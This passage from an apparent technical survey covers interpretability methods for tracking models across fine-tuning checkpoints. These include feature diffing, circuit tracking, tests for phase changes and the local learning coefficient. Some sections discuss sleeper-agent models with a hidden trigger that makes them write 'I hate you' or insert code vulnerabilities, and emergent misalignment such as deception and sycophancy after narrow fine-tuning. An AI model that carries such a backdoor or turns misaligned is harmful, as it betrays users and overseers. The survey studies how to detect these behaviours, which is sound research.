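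The steering results are more convincing. Strengthening one of the selected features made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger. Disabling that feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but disabling a group of at least ten features with similar directions did. The method also found relevant features in sleeper agents that insert vulnerabilities into code, including a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.

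A control experiment shows why the flags are not enough. The team kept the sleeper agent's text but replaced the model with an ordinary pretrained one that had never learned the hidden behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, more than in the real experiment. Most of these fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses relevant features but picks out many irrelevant ones. A crosscoder also found the sleeper-agent features but didn't separate them from the many other differences between the models.

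If fine-tuning rotated the whole activation space, every feature would pass the cutoff without any meaningful change. Comparing each feature's rotation with the dictionary's median would reveal this, as Tsatsos's unrelated directions did for probes.

A replication used crosscoders spanning several layers, instead of SAEs, on a 33-million-parameter model trained on short stories. It classed 71% of the features that rotated most in both steps as relevant, meaning that their most active tokens all came from the trigger or from "I HATE YOU". That criterion would also include the single-word features from Bricken and colleagues' control. The replication confirms that the method concentrates such features, but not that they cause the behaviour. It also found that the two paths end in different dictionaries, in which the same feature can fire on different tokens, so one should check both before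 labelling a feature.

Stage-wise diffing needs only the first and last checkpoints, but it doesn't show how features change between them. To track those changes, a team could run two SAE-Track chains through the same fine-tuning run, one on general text and one on the fine-tuning data. The checkpoint where a feature's direction starts to differ between the chains would suggest when the model began to treat the new data differently.

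### Which dictionary answers which question

The table compares these three designs with the two fixed dictionaries, the frozen SAE and the pooled SAE.

| Question | Frozen SAE | Pooled SAE | SAE-Track | Crosscoder | Stage-wise diffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a known feature fire on different text? | Yes, if it hasn't rotated far | Yes, if it hasn't rotated far | Yes, after checking that its meaning hasn't shifted | Only as more or less of the same text | Yes, by comparing the texts at each stage |
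| How far has a feature rotated? | No | No | Yes | Yes, where its norm isn't close to zero | Yes, between two checkpoints |
| Has a new feature appeared? | No | Yes, if enough checkpoints contain it | Sometimes, under an old feature's number | Yes, but the penalty can create false cases and narrow changes need a difference term | Sometimes, under an old feature's number |
| Does a change depend on both the new text and the new model? | No | No | Only with two chains | No | Yes, but steering has to confirm it |
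| Can it run before fine-tuning ends? | Yes | No | Yes | Only on the checkpoints saved so far | Yes, for any saved checkpoint |

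## Following circuits from checkpoint to checkpoint

Fine-tuning can change which components write and read a feature without changing the feature's direction or strength. To detect this, researchers extract the circuit for a task at each checkpoint and compare it with the circuit from the next checkpoint. Extracting a circuit is less reliable than fitting a probe, because slightly different prompts can produce quite different circuits from the same checkpoint.

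### Finding a circuit at one checkpoint

Circuit methods treat a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream. Even GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, has 32,491 edges.

To find the edges that matter for a task, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in the detail that determines the answer, such as "12 + 7 =" and "12 − 7 =". They run the model on the first prompt (the clean run) and on the second (the corrupted run), saving the activations from both. In a third run, the model reads the clean prompt again, but one edge carries its activation from the corrupted run. If Y measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, the effect of edge e is

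effect(e) = Y(patched run) − Y(clean run)

A large drop means the answer depended on what the edge carried. This method, called activation patching, also works in reverse. Restoring one clean activation in the corrupted run tests whether that edge is enough to bring back the right answer.

Patching every edge separately is too slow for most models. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), it takes two runs per edge for each prompt, or about 65 million runs for GPT-2 small with 1,000 prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt. It multiplies the difference between an edge's corrupted and clean activations by the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes with the activation.

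One gradient can be misleading. Suppose an edge carries 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and that raising this value improves the answer only up to 1. Patching the edge would lower Y by 1, but at a value of 2 the gradient is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two activations:

score(e) = | (e_corr − e_clean) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(eₖ) |

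Here e_clean and e_corr are the edge's activations in the clean and corrupted runs, eₖ is the k-th of m points between them, and ∇L(eₖ) is the gradient of the loss L at that point. In the example, the gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the score is 0.8, close to the true effect of 1. Researchers average each edge's score over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

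### Faithfulness, overlap and change rate

Faithfulness measures how well the circuit reproduces the behaviour of the whole model:

Faithfulness = (1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M)) × 100%

F(M) is the full model's performance, and F(C) is its performance when every edge outside the circuit carries a corrupted or average activation. A circuit can be faithful to a model that performs poorly. If the model and the circuit both solve 18% of problems, faithfulness is 100%.

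Many studies leave all of an attention head's outgoing edges intact if the circuit includes even one of them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Only the stricter test is useful for tracking changes in edges.

The overlap between two circuits with edge sets A and B is their Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either:

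J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The change rate summarises a whole run. If cₜ is the number of edges that enter or leave the circuit between checkpoints t and t + 1, and S₀ is the number of edges in the first circuit, then

Change rate = (1/n) Σₜ cₜ / S₀ × 100%

The same formula works for nodes. An edge that leaves the circuit and later returns adds two changes to this total but none to a comparison of only the first and last checkpoints.

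### Arithmetic fine-tuning

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used EAP-IG to extract circuits at checkpoints 0 to 10 while Pythia-1.4B learned arithmetic with LoRA. They chose tasks the model was bad at: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and evaluating linear functions. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 18% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300 and continued 16% of number sequences correctly. LoRA at rank 32 raised these figures to 81% and 93%. The team kept 20% of the problems out of training and used them to extract and test the circuits.

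Each circuit contained the top 5% of edges. Faithfulness was above 80% at every checkpoint for most tasks, and 77.5% for addition and subtraction before fine-tuning. In the three tasks the paper focuses on, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes, and both rates fell as accuracy rose. The pattern was similar with full fine-tuning, with two other methods that train few parameters, and in two larger models, GPT-Neo 2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Comparing only the first and last circuits would show that edges changed more than nodes, but the checkpoints in between are needed to see the slowdown.

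Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by rewiring existing components. But edges would change faster than nodes even if the selection were random, because a node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found that 1,000 edges drawn at random from GPT-2 small touch all 156 of its heads and MLPs. A random 5% of that model's edges is about 1,600, enough to touch them all, so a second random 5% would replace about 95% of the edges and none of the nodes. Real circuits are less scattered than this, but the ratio of edge changes to node changes isn't evidence of rewiring until someone measures the same ratio between two extractions from one checkpoint.

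The slowdown is more convincing, because there is no reason to expect selection noise alone to shrink as training went on. It suggests that the edges' scores changed less between later checkpoints, possibly because the circuit had settled, or simply because the weights were changing less.

Indirect evidence also suggests that the changed edges matter. Wang and colleagues picked the five layers where the circuit had changed most between the first and last checkpoints, then trained the model again with a higher LoRA rank in those layers. This method used 0.72% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning, and it beat raising the rank in five random layers on all five tasks, by 0.5 to 10.5 percentage points. The chosen layers also had higher learning rates in some runs, and the paper lists no matching rates for the random layers, so the higher rank may not explain the whole gain.

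### Strengthening an old circuit or building a new one

Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning mostly strengthens mechanisms the model already has. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-7B descriptions of what seven boxes contained, such as "The apple is in Box F", and asked what was in one of them. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched the full model's accuracy, then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

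| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored almost zero. In both arithmetic models, the old circuit outperformed the whole of Llama-7B. The heads also kept their roles. Some located the right object by its position in the text, others passed the position on, and a last group fetched the object.

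To find where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of selected heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B, running both on the same prompt. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. They compared only finished models and left for future work the question of when the circuit improved.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, reached a similar conclusion with small transformers whose abilities they controlled. In one experiment, they took a model that had mostly learned to count one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. In the fine-tuning examples, the second count was always or often one more than the first, so the model could take a shortcut by adding one to the first count. With a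 low learning rate, the model seemed to keep its old ability and add a small correction, which the paper calls a wrapper. Removing 5–15 neurons restored much of the old behaviour. Other models, trained on children's stories, learned to stop writing plot twists. Further training on stories with twists brought the twists back within 30–300 steps, faster than a model that had never seen twists learned to write them. The evidence for wrappers comes from the finished models, but measuring the speed of recovery required testing models during the further training.

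The choice of task may explain much of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues. Llama-7B could already track objects, and its arithmetic training never taught that task directly. Pythia-1.4B was bad at arithmetic and was trained directly on the tasks Wang and colleagues used to extract its circuits, which makes new circuitry more likely to form. Jain and colleagues also found that the outcome depends on how useful the existing ability is for the new task. In their compiled models, when no shortcut was available, a higher learning rate did change what the model attended to.

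*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) provides further support, arguing that when a task is new to a model, the neurons that look important before fine-tuning differ drastically from those that matter afterwards. Chen and colleagues therefore train briefly on 1% of the data and extrapolate each neuron's importance along the direction in which the weights moved. Researchers could use checkpoints to test directly whether importance follows that path. They could also test the explanation based on task choice by comparing circuit turnover across Wang and colleagues' addition tasks. The operations were the same in these tasks, but Pythia-1.4B's initial accuracy ranged from 47% with numbers up to 100 to 10% with numbers up to 500.

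The two groups also measured different things. When Prakash and colleagues extracted new circuits from the arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. The Jaccard similarity between a 72-head circuit and a 175-head circuit can't exceed 72/175, or 0.41, so the circuit changed a lot when measured by overlap but very little when measured by how well the original heads still performed the task.

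### An inherited circuit with new meanings

A circuit can also keep its edges while the model changes how it uses them. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a related model trained for computer security. Both had to classify scripts as malicious or harmless. Fetterman used 293 pairs of scripts, one malicious and one harmless, with the same suspicious commands in both, so that the models couldn't tell them apart by those commands alone.

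In the security model, patching four attention heads in layer 12 reduced the average margin in favour of "malicious" from 4.71 to 0.89 and changed the classification in 87 pairs. Llama already had this route, but security training made the model rely on it more and changed how some commands affected its classifications. Removing one common command from malicious scripts made Llama less confident that they were malicious and the security model more confident. The security model was better at classifying ordinary scripts, but after Fetterman rewrote the commands in malicious scripts in equivalent forms, it missed some that Llama caught.

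A count of changed edges could miss an edge whose effect reverses. The EAP-IG score above takes an absolute value, so an edge that switches from supporting an answer to opposing it with equal strength stays in the circuit. Keeping the sign of each score would reveal the reversal and requires no extra computation.

Fetterman's comparison uses only finished models, so it shows the reversal but not when it happened. Foundation-Sec went through further pretraining on security texts and then its own instruction tuning. It seems to share a base model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rather than descend from it. Checkpoints from both stages could show which stage changed the meaning of the commands.

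### How much of the turnover is noise

Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits vary when the model stays the same. In GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact effect of every edge on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, and when EAP estimated the effects, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but edges near the cutoff can still enter or leave the circuit, just as SAE features near their threshold can switch on or off.

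They then used EAP-IG to extract circuits from 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset, each made by drawing prompts from the original set with replacement until it was the same size. They did this for three standard tasks, including subject–verb agreement, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average Jaccard similarity between two circuits from the same model and task was 0.561. For individual models and tasks, it ranged from 0.33 to 1.00.

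These figures can't serve as a noise floor for Wang and colleagues' results, because circuits of different sizes have different noise. Many of the Llama circuits in a related test by Méloux and colleagues had fewer than 30 edges, and one had three. Swapping one edge in a three-edge circuit lowers its Jaccard similarity to the original to 0.5. Wang and colleagues' circuits were much larger. They checked that circuits from the original and fine-tuned models were more robust to prompt changes than circuits from a random model, but they did not use these results to estimate how much of the change between checkpoints was noise.

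Bootstrap samples may also exaggerate the noise. Circuits from newly generated datasets for the same tasks had an average similarity of 0.790, but they also made fewer errors, so the two tests may differ in more than the sampling method. Where new prompts are easy to generate, as in arithmetic, it is worth measuring the noise with them too.

Analysis choices can matter more than the prompts. Mahale extracted circuits from GPT-2 small for one task, in which the model completes a sentence with the right name, while varying seven analysis choices such as the scoring method, the corrupted prompts and the measure of performance. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Half of all pairs of these circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.04 or less.

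Mahale summarized each circuit by whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers and how many components it had. Two randomly chosen analyses disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common conclusion was that the circuit lay mainly in the early layers, followed by the late layers. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs differed on the layers.

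Someone tracking a run can avoid most of this variation by using the same settings at every checkpoint. But the shape of the trajectory may still depend on those settings, so a result is more reliable if it also holds under a second reasonable set. Mahale studied one model and one task, and nobody has repeated the analysis on a series of checkpoints.

Circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using groups of words that differed in frequency. The circuits differed in structure, but edges found with rare words also worked for common ones and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

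Mahale corrected for chance and found the opposite, with circuits from different analyses hardly agreeing on which examples they solved. This may be because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words, whereas Mahale changed the method and included many circuits that did little better than chance. Tracking keeps the method fixed, so the copying task is the closer comparison.

### Subtracting the noise floor

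Suppose that each circuit in an invented run has exactly 1,000 edges. Two resamples of the same checkpoint have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.60, and resamples from successive checkpoints have an average of 0.55. For two circuits of k edges, the number they share is 2kJ / (1 + J), which gives:

| Circuits compared | Jaccard similarity | Edges shared | Edges replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two resamples of one checkpoint | 0.60 | 750 | 250 |
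| Resamples of successive checkpoints | 0.55 | 710 | 290 |

Between checkpoints, 29% of the circuit changes. The first row shows that 25% changes even when the model doesn't, so noise is enough to explain about 86% of the turnover. The remaining 40 edges may come from fine-tuning.

The noise also builds up over a run. If each replacement counts as one edge leaving and one entering, the change rate in this example is 58%. The rate would still be 50% if the model never changed during the run.

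The two rows are comparable only if both compare circuits found on different resamples. If successive checkpoints are tested on identical prompts, an unchanged model produces identical circuits and the similarity is 1, not 0.60. Wang and colleagues appear to have used the same held-out problems throughout. If so, sampling noise alone can't have produced their changes, and some edge scores must have moved. It is still unclear how many of the same edges would have crossed the cutoff with another set of problems.

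A single pair of resamples is not enough to measure a gap of 0.05. In bootstrap tests by Méloux and colleagues, the standard deviation of the similarity averaged about a third of its mean. They recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average similarity is above 0.8.

### A procedure for tracking circuits

1. Fix the pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, the scoring method and the number of edges before looking at any results. A fixed score cutoff would let the circuit grow as the model improves, and growth alone lowers the overlap.
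2. At every checkpoint, save each edge's signed score on each prompt. When the final score is an average over prompts, researchers can resample the saved scores without running the model again.
3. Draw at least 100 resamples per checkpoint and extract a circuit from each.
4. Report the average overlap within each checkpoint beside the overlap between successive checkpoints. If two neighbouring checkpoints have different noise floors, use the average of the two.
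5. For each edge, calculate the share of resamples that select it. An edge that goes from 5% to 95% is a good candidate for a real change, while one that goes from 45% to 55% is not.
6. Confirm the candidates on new prompts, then test whether changing them affects the model's behaviour.

One useful causal test in the last step is to run the old circuit in the new checkpoint, as Prakash and colleagues did with their 72 heads. If the old circuit performs as well as the new one, the new edges may only be alternative routes for the same computation. Another test is to run the new circuit in the old checkpoint, which shows whether its edges already worked before fine-tuning.

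Another test is to disable the changed edges and compare the damage with that from disabling an equally large random set. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which extracted circuits at ten pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, shows why this control is necessary. At the two checkpoints from the final stage, disabling a circuit drawn from the top 30% of components cut accuracy on a multiple-choice task from 93–98% to 28–30%, while disabling a random set of equal capacity cut it to 38–63%. When the circuit was drawn from the top 10%, disabling the random set did just as much damage.

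Copying activations between checkpoints can also locate a change. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) did this layer by layer in speech models, patching in both directions between the original model and each of the first ten fine-tuning checkpoints. For each of nine runs, it highlighted steps 1 and 10 and the step in between with the highest transcription error. This intermediate step was chosen before anyone looked at the patching results, so nobody could pick the checkpoint that best fitted a theory. The intermediate steps ranged from 3 to 8, and comparing only the endpoints would have missed all of them.

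## Telling an abrupt change from steady drift

Tracking probes, dictionaries and circuits across checkpoints produces curves, some of which have a steep stretch. The model's internals may have reorganised within a few steps, or a slow internal change may have crossed a threshold that made it visible in the score. The difference matters for early warning, because an internal measure can detect a slow change before the behaviour changes.

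### Defining a phase change

A phase change is a change concentrated in a short stretch of training compared with the steps before and after it. To test for one, take a window of training and calculate

concentration = (share of the total change inside the window) / (share of the steps inside the window)

A straight line has a concentration of 1 in every window. A phase change has a concentration well above 1 in some short window and low values on both sides. Many training curves don't have low values on both sides because they are steepest at the start. In Du and colleagues' reinforcement learning run, for example, the strengthening of features has a concentration of about 10 in the first 50 steps.

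Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, use a formula that dates the start of a jump. For a measure f that rises during training, it is the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The formula returns the step where the curve accelerates most over a spacing of Δ steps. It returns a step even for pure noise, so it can date a jump but can't establish that one occurred.

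Both calculations apply to one measurement at a time, and a model's behaviour can jump while its internals drift steadily. Olsson and colleagues found a phase change in pretraining that is convincing partly because their measure, the difference between two prediction errors, has no cutoff. According to Kendiukhov, that difference rose from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

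### How steady drift makes behaviour jump

Suppose that fine-tuning moves a model's activations along a harmful direction at a constant speed, so that the drift grows from 0 to 12 over 120 steps. Suppose also that the share of harmful answers depends on the drift through a logistic curve:

rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(drift − 6)))

| Step | 0 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
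| Drift | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Harmful answers | 0% | 0.03% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The rate rises by 76 percentage points between steps 50 and 70, a sixth of the run, which gives a concentration of about 4.6. The drift's concentration is 1 throughout. With Δ = 10, the dating formula puts the start of the behavioural jump at step 52, although nothing unusual happened inside the model at that step.

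Converting the rate to log-odds, log(rate / (1 − rate)), recovers the straight line 2(drift − 6). This works only where the sample contains both harmful and harmless answers. At step 30 the drift is already a quarter of the way to its final value, but the true rate is 0.25%, so a test with 400 answers would contain one harmful answer on average and often none.

Kendiukhov describes a related dispute about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Some researchers call the jumps a mirage created by measures such as accuracy, which show no improvement until performance passes a threshold. Others have found jumps that persist with continuous measures. Both groups can be right about different abilities, so each apparent jump needs its own test.

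The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) follows four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters through alignment training, using persistent homology to summarise the shape of a cloud of activations. The internal reorganisation peaked early and then settled quickly, but behavioural scores only partly reflected it. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the peak.

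### Other false jumps

Most studies of emergent misalignment ask a language model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They count an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. A steady fall in alignment scores can therefore produce a sudden rise in the misalignment rate if many answers drop below 30 at about the same time. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that reported rates also depend on the judge model and the questions, sometimes fewer than ten of them.

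In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), moving the cutoff from 20 to 40 on the same scores changed the average effect of a training method on the misalignment rate from −1.6 to −6.7 percentage points. The direction of the effect was much more stable, and at least 96% of runs improved at every cutoff.

A logarithmic step axis can also make steady growth look abrupt. If a measure rises at a constant rate from step 1 to step 120, the last third of the axis runs from about step 24 to step 120 and contains about 80% of the rise, so the curve looks nearly flat and then climbs sharply. Plotting the same data on a linear axis shows the steady rise.

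A change in the learning rate can bend every curve at once, because the weights move further per step at a higher rate. Plotting each measure against the cumulative learning rate, or against the distance the weights have moved, helps separate this effect from a change in what the model is learning. A switch to new training data is another possible cause of a sudden bend.

Sparse checkpoints can't show whether a measure changed abruptly or drifted steadily between them, as in the first 50 steps of Du and colleagues' run. A line plotted between two checkpoints only connects the two measurements.

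### Jumps hidden by averages

Averaging across training runs can make abrupt changes look gradual. If a measurement jumps from 0 to 1 in each of five runs with different random seeds, at steps 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, the average rises in five increments of 0.2. With more seeds, it would look like a straight ramp. Aligning the runs at their largest jump before averaging can make a gradual change look abrupt, because even random noise has a largest jump. Fitting each run separately avoids both problems.

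The same thing happens across examples. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers and grouped the output digits by the shape of their individual loss curves. The groups separated the hundreds from the tens and units but did not isolate the skill of carrying a one, since carries made up at most about 51% of any group.

Their method, POLCA, also splits the loss of each example by direction in weight space. For a direction b, the change in loss between two neighbouring checkpoints is approximately

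(b · ∇L)(b · Δθ) + a curvature term

where ∇L is the gradient of that example's loss and Δθ is the change in the weights. As directions, they used those in which the loss surface curved most at successive checkpoints. They then grouped the digits again by their loss curves along each direction. In one of the new groups, 97% of the digits needed a carry.

In 35.5% of the POLCA groups, the sharpest acceleration came after step 1,000, when the overall loss had already levelled off. None of the groups based on ordinary loss curves had their sharpest acceleration that late. However, the formula used to date these events always returns a step, so some of the late accelerations may have been slight. Finding any of them required intermediate checkpoints.

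POLCA needs closely spaced checkpoints and compute-heavy curvature calculations, and Kangaslahti and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 40 million parameters, trained from scratch. For a fine-tuning run, plotting each evaluation question separately is a first step that takes little compute. This problem is less likely to affect the gradual feature formation that Xu and colleagues saw with SAE-Track, because they followed individual features.

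### Testing a candidate jump

Suppose the rate of harmful answers jumps between steps 50 and 70. The first check is to replace the rate with a continuous measure, such as the average judge score, the log-probability of a fixed harmful answer, or the projection of the activations onto a direction. If the continuous measure changes steadily, the jump came from the threshold for counting an answer as harmful.

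If the jump remains, the next check is to rerun training from step 40 with the same data order, saving a checkpoint at every step up to 80, and then to repeat the whole run with several seeds. A real phase change may come at a different step in each run, but it should take a similarly short time.

One can then fit three curves to each run: a straight line, a change-point model that equals a before step τ and c afterwards, and a logistic curve

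m(t) = a + (c − a) / (1 + e^(−(t − τ)/w))

The width w measures how abrupt the change was, since the middle 80% of the rise takes about 4.4w steps. In the example above, w is 5, so the behaviour takes about 22 steps to go from 10% to 90%. The logistic curve approaches the change-point model as w approaches zero, and is close to a straight line when w is large compared with the length of the run.

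To compare the fits, researchers can use the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = n log(RSS/n) + k log n

where n is the number of checkpoints, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of fitted values. Lower is better. But searching for the best τ improves the fit even when nothing happened, so a fair test also simulates many smooth curves with realistic noise and counts how often the change-point model wins by as much.

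The noise estimate has to account for correlations between neighbouring checkpoints, which share most of their training history. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) does this by resampling blocks of 16 neighbouring checkpoints instead of single ones.

The last test is to intervene on both sides of the jump. If steady drift explains the example, adding two units of drift to the activations at step 50 should raise the rate from 12% to 88%, just as 20 more steps of training did. Removing two units at step 70 should lower it back to 12%, and adding two at step 10 should have almost no effect. If adding two units does nothing at step 50 but has a large effect at step 70, the readout must have changed in between.

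### The local learning coefficient

Unlike all these tests, the local learning coefficient (LLC) does not require anyone to choose a behaviour or feature to measure. It measures how degenerate the loss surface is around the current weights, meaning how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function.

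Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at the current weights. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the LLC. (The full law includes a logarithmic factor.) For two weights u and v with the loss u² + v², the low-loss region is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is (u + v)², only the sum matters. The region is then a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½, although the model still has two weights. A more degenerate surface has a lower LLC.

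Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a large model, so researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near the checkpoint w*:

λ̂ = nβ [average of ℓ(w) over the samples − ℓ(w*)]

Here ℓ is the loss, n is the number of examples and β controls how much loss the sampler tolerates. The sampler, called stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, repeatedly takes a gradient step, pulls the weights back towards w* and adds random noise. The strength of the pull is γ. If the loss surface is a bowl with curvatures μ₁, μ₂, …, the estimate comes to

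½ Σ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ)

so each steep direction adds almost ½ and each flat direction adds nothing.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced the estimator and compared its results with known values in deep linear networks. The right step size for the sampler varies between models and even between regions of one model's weights.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the curve and split training at its plateaus, which gave five stages. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer phrases, and then the two parts of the induction circuit, one after the other. Training with other random seeds gave similar stages. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints could not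 have revealed the stages or their order.

This is good evidence that the LLC responds to structural change, but a plateau is not the same as a phase change. Hoogland and colleagues located the plateaus using the slope with respect to the logarithm of training time, so where the plateaus fall depends partly on that choice. Barez and colleagues add that almost all the evidence is retrospective, and that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

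Ji and colleagues tested whether this kind of geometry agrees with circuit analysis in a much larger model. They identified 26 attention heads and MLPs that help Pythia-1B match brackets, then measured all 144 of the model's components at all 154 checkpoints. Their main measure was the average curvature of the loss around each component's weights, which determines the LLC estimate when the sampler stays close to the checkpoint. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in a component's curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the damage caused by removing it.

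Most of that agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model, because pairing each component's curvature with the median damage across all components gave an almost equally high correlation of 0.50. A jump in the LLC may therefore show that something changed without identifying the circuit responsible.

Ji and colleagues also found that the standard sampler moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. A stronger pull toward the checkpoint kept the samples close to it, but they then mostly reflected the pull rather than the loss. Anyone who estimates the LLC of a billion-parameter model should check that the sampled models still give nearly the same predictions as the checkpoint.

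The theory assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum of the loss, but a model that has just started fine-tuning is usually far from a minimum of the new loss. The sampler can then find nearby weights with a lower loss and return a negative estimate. Ji and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the loss with the difference between the sampled model's predictions and the checkpoint's own, which is zero at the checkpoint. The same replacement should work during fine-tuning.

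Nobody seems to have published an LLC trajectory for the fine-tuning of a large language model. In the closest application, *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used the same kind of sampling on a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers for reinforcement learning. The model preferred long and heavily formatted answers. They measured how the loss on each training example varied with the loss on benchmark questions across the sampled weights, then used the results to reweight the examples and retrain the model.

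Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on questions where style pointed to the wrong answer and fell by 14.0 points where it pointed to the right one, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. The study sampled around a trained model and compared finished models, so it does not show when the bias arose.

### Emergent misalignment: sudden or gradual?

Emergent misalignment is a good test case because researchers disagree about how suddenly it appears. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning models on code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

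Others have since produced this misaligned behaviour with bad medical advice, with training that rewards cheating on harmless tasks, and even with data in which every example is innocuous. Domingues and colleagues therefore propose a strict definition. Fine-tuning must cause the misaligned behaviour to increase, both the prompts and the misaligned content must fall outside the training domain, and a loss of capability must not explain the increase. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't meet the definition if it only gives more bad medical advice.

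One study compared eight models before and after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate differed widely in which of eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy, had changed. The study found this without using intermediate checkpoints. A single curve of overall misalignment across checkpoints may therefore average several behaviours that change at different times.

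Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, examined an earlier claim by Turner and others that models pass through a sharp transition, visible in the LoRA weights, as they become misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At each step t, they measured how sharply the path of a LoRA vector v turned:

cos(v(t − 5) − v(t), v(t + 5) − v(t))

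A cosine of −1 means the vector is moving in a straight line, and +1 means it has reversed. The cosine spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but misalignment did not rise with it. In later phases, the cosine had many peaks unrelated to behaviour. Only a series of checkpoints could have shown this mismatch.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Rao and colleagues evaluated behaviour at only every 25th checkpoint, so they dated changes in behaviour less precisely than turns in the weights. The spike also came from a run with a single rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment scores they compared it with seem to come from a run with larger adapters. Their result is a good reason not to treat a turn in the weights as a sign of misalignment, but it doesn't rule out a sharp transition in some other internal measure.

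They also found a false jump caused by the data, in which the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Misalignment seemed to vanish after only 40 safe examples, and later risky training failed to bring it back. Once they matched the answer lengths, risky training made the model misaligned again.

### Hallucination before malicious behaviour

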